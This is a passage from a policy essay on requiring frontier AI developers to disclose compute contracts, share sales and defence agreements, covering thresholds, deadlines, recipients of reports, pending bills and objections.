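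A covered developer would still need to know which contracts to report, and a threshold in operations per second could produce odd results. At the roughly $8,400 per chip per month that Google agreed to pay SpaceX, $4 billion a year rents about 40,000 chips. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, together they perform 4 × 10¹⁹. President Biden's order required companies to report clusters of 10²⁰ or more, so a $40 billion contract at $4 billion a year could have gone unreported. With chips two and a half times as fast, the same contract would have reached the threshold. Dollars and megawatts are cruder measures of what a developer can train, but both sides know when they sign whether the contract meets the threshold.

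### When the deadline should start

A disclosure deadline could run from several dates in this example. The companies sign on 4 January and the share sale closes on 8 February, but the chips might not arrive until 2028, and the developer might start its largest training run months after that. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) discusses requiring developers to notify the government before a frontier training run and to report large data centres and large foreign cloud jobs. Officials notified of a run would learn about a model that will actually exist, but the notice could come a year or more after the contract that made the run possible.

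Disclosure at signing gives the earliest reliable warning. But plans change, so the rule should also require updates when the parties cancel, expand or delay the capacity. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest a similar combination for dangerous capabilities, with regular reports and extra ones when a developer makes a major decision in between. For contracts, regular reports would catch a cloud agreement that starts small and grows, which Form 8-K can miss.

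Parties could try to avoid a signing rule by keeping their commitments short. Anthropic's contract with SpaceX, for example, was worth nearly $45 billion over its full term but committed Anthropic to less than $4 billion. A rule could require disclosure of both the full value and the amount the developer is committed to pay. Basing the threshold on the full value would keep a 90-day exit clause from exempting a contract.

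### Who should read the reports

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) sorts information by who would receive it. Evidence of harm, dangerous capabilities and safeguards would go to governments, to independent experts and to other developers that contribute reports. Only governments would receive commercially sensitive details of development, including the cloud providers, computing resources and data-centre locations a developer uses for training. Officials would therefore learn where the developer in the example trained its models, but the public would not. The paper leaves open when developers should report.

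Proposals from 2026 would make more information public. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each company log all its computing by type of work and publish audited totals. In their illustration, research to make models more capable takes 66 per cent of the computing at a company that is not slowing down, and 20 per cent at one that is. The public would see the percentages but not the underlying logs.

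A California bill would make something similar compulsory. White reported in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that State Senator Josh Becker and Attorney General Rob Bonta presented the Keeping Human Control of AI Act on 7 December 2026. According to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*, large developers would have to publish monthly, independently verified reports on how they divide computing among reducing risks, research and development, and serving customers. These reports would fill one of the gaps in the table.

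The same bill would let state officials limit the computing power developers use to build more capable systems, which is far more contentious than reporting. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, endorsed the bill but expected good objections to its main provisions. The reports would be useful even if legislators removed the limits. Mowshowitz was more confident about a companion bill, AB 1, which would put outside evaluators inside the labs. Those evaluators might see how a contract works in practice, though their job would be to assess risks, not to publish agreements.

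Internal use of AI also raises the question of who should read which disclosures. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) reviews the benefits and risks of disclosing how developers use unreleased models and what safeguards they apply. Its framework can inform both public documents and the confidential reports that SB 53 requires. In October, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) described a plan from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation that would give the federal government more information about AI's role in developing new models. Neither proposal focuses on supply contracts, but a regulator who knew how much work a developer gave its own models could interpret the capacity figures much better.

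### Bills in Congress that come close

The AUDIT AI Act is the bill that comes closest on compute financing, but it would cover the provider in the example and not the developer, which is private. *Four Senators Want Public Companies to Show Investors the Debt and Deals* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Senators Mark Warner, Angela Alsobrooks, John Kennedy and Mike Rounds introduced the bill on 19 November 2026 and that it would give the SEC 180 days to write rules. Non-financial public companies would have to identify AI infrastructure entities and financing arrangements, including leases and guarantees. The SEC could also ask for ownership stakes, major counterparties and contractual commitments, according to the news agency IANS.

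Another bill, from Senators Chris Coons, Katie Britt, Brian Schatz and James Lankford, would have the Federal Trade Commission enforce disclosure by certain AI companies, Gold reported for Semafor. Giving the job to the commission could help, because its authority doesn't depend on whether a company has sold shares to the public.

H.R. 8488, a bill in the U.S. Congress, would require the companies behind an AI data centre to publish a single joint disclosure. This might cover the provider in the example, but a developer that only rents capacity could argue that it isn't involved in developing, owning or operating the building. The U.S. Senate's *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026* (2026), another Warner bill, would collect figures on electricity and water use. Electricity use would roughly indicate a site's capacity, but not which developer was using it.

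Unless Congress passes them first, all these bills lapse the day before the imaginary signing.

### Notice before or after

The US already requires advance notice of some events. Antitrust agencies get 30 days' notice of large share purchases, and California gets 21 days' notice before OpenAI's nonprofit consents to a change of control. Another of Warner's bills, the Secure AI Act, would give the National Security Agency access to frontier models at least 21 days before release, according to the law firm King & Spalding's *From voluntary engagement to mandatory access*. The White House's voluntary framework allows for access up to 30 days before release.

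Advance notice makes most sense when someone has the power to intervene and the event is hard to undo. Releasing a model's weights is the clearest case, since nobody can recall them. A change of control also qualifies, since a new owner could dismiss the safety team on the first day. A compute contract usually doesn't need advance notice, because a report four days after signing still comes long before the chips arrive.

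Delays in disclosure also need limits. The Defense Department hides its database entries for 90 days, whether or not a particular contract is sensitive. The Form 8-K rule for cyberattacks is better because the Attorney General must make a written finding for each delay, and the delays normally total at most 120 days. An AI rule could do the same and also require public notice of each delay, so that outsiders at least know a report exists.

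### The same deal under a better rule

A rule that combined these ideas might cover every developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI. Developers would send a fuller report to a regulator and publish a shorter one, both under the same four-business-day deadline. The table applies this rule to the example.

| Event | Regulator receives | Public receives |
|---|---|---|
| Compute contract, signed 4 January | Full contract, sites and security terms, by 8 January | Parties, capacity, delivery dates, full value, minimum commitment and exit rights, by 8 January |
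| Sale of 6 per cent, signed 4 January | Full agreement, by 8 January | Buyer, size of stake and any special rights, by 8 January |
| Defence agreement, signed 4 January | Full terms, through officials with security clearance, by 8 January | Uses that differ from the developer's ordinary policy, by 8 January, or by 8 May after the longest delay |
| Computing split | Logs on request | Audited percentages, every quarter |
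| Change of control | 21 days before completion | Four business days after signing |

Under this rule, the public would learn about the $40 billion contract on the same day whether the provider was Amazon or a small specialist, and whether or not the developer was listed. The defence agreement would qualify because of what it permits, so even a $1 order with unusual terms would count.

The row on defence is probably the weakest part. Congress would have to reconcile it with classification law, and the department would object, as it did when Anthropic tried to set limits. A compromise could require the developer to publish only whether it had agreed to depart from its usage policy, and to send the details to the congressional committees that oversee the military.

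### Objections and replies

Competitive harm is as much an objection here as to extending securities law, and Kolt and colleagues list it among the obstacles to reporting. A rule that covers every large developer would spread the harm evenly, and it could keep prices out of the public version of each report. But foreign competitors could read American reports without publishing their own. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests making access to the latest AI chips conditional on joining the regulatory scheme, but that wouldn't affect a Chinese developer that trains on Chinese chips.

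A list of the places where developers train their best models would also interest spies and saboteurs. Sending it only to the government helps, but the government's copy becomes a target, and Kolt and colleagues warn that malicious actors could intercept reports or that recipients could misuse them. A cautious regulator might routinely collect only the state and the power capacity, and inspect exact addresses when necessary. Keeping the buildings secret is less realistic, because a site that draws a gigawatt needs land, permits and a grid connection, so its neighbours will know about it. But the public version can leave out the sensitive fact of which building holds a particular model's weights.

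Some companies fear that reporting would disrupt negotiations. The SEC accepted a version of this argument when it removed letters of intent from Form 8-K, and a rule that starts at signing avoids most of the problem. Disclosure might also change what parties put in writing. Kolt and colleagues make a similar point about safety tests: some developers might test less rigorously if they had to disclose the results. If developers had to publish the limits in their military contracts, an agency might insist on a contract without limits and settle them informally. A rule can't prevent this, but it can require the developer to state that the contract contains no limits beyond the law, which would let critics ask why.

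A regulator could also receive too many trivial reports. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) mentions reporting fatigue in its discussion of incident reports, and the risk is real for rules that cover thousands of companies. The filings that Strauss and colleagues counted come to roughly 2,700 a year. But Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that five to ten American companies are at the frontier. If ten companies each signed 20 reportable agreements a year, the regulator would receive 200 reports, fewer than one per working day.

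The remaining question is whether anyone could use them. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that is usually sceptical of regulation, describes existing government institutions as poorly equipped to evaluate frontier AI risks. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, supports SB 53's approach of trusting companies to disclose evidence while giving the state the means to check it, but concludes that California must still strengthen its evaluation capacity. Expertise is scarce, and the state and the companies recruit from the same small group. One of the report's writers now works at the California office that receives incident reports, and another has joined Anthropic.

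According to Lawfare, the Trump administration is considering a self-regulatory organisation, an industry body whose rules would legally bind every frontier developer. Such a body might find experts more easily than a government agency, but it would be a poor place to send unredacted supply contracts unless its staff were independent of the companies competing for the same chips.

Contracts are easier to use than most safety evidence. An analyst with a spreadsheet can add up capacity by delivery date, whereas judging whether a model could help make a biological weapon takes a laboratory. Regulators can also compare the two sides' reports. Elon Musk described exit terms for the Anthropic contract that differed from those in SpaceX's prospectus. If both parties had been required to report, an official could have asked which version was right. The information would be more useful to a regulator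 that could act on it, for example by scheduling tests before a large cluster came online.

Publishing part of each report also means oversight doesn't depend on one agency. Outsiders spotted the voting thresholds in Anthropic's charter and the missing "safely" in OpenAI's tax return. If those documents had gone only to a regulator, outsiders could not have known whether anyone had read them.
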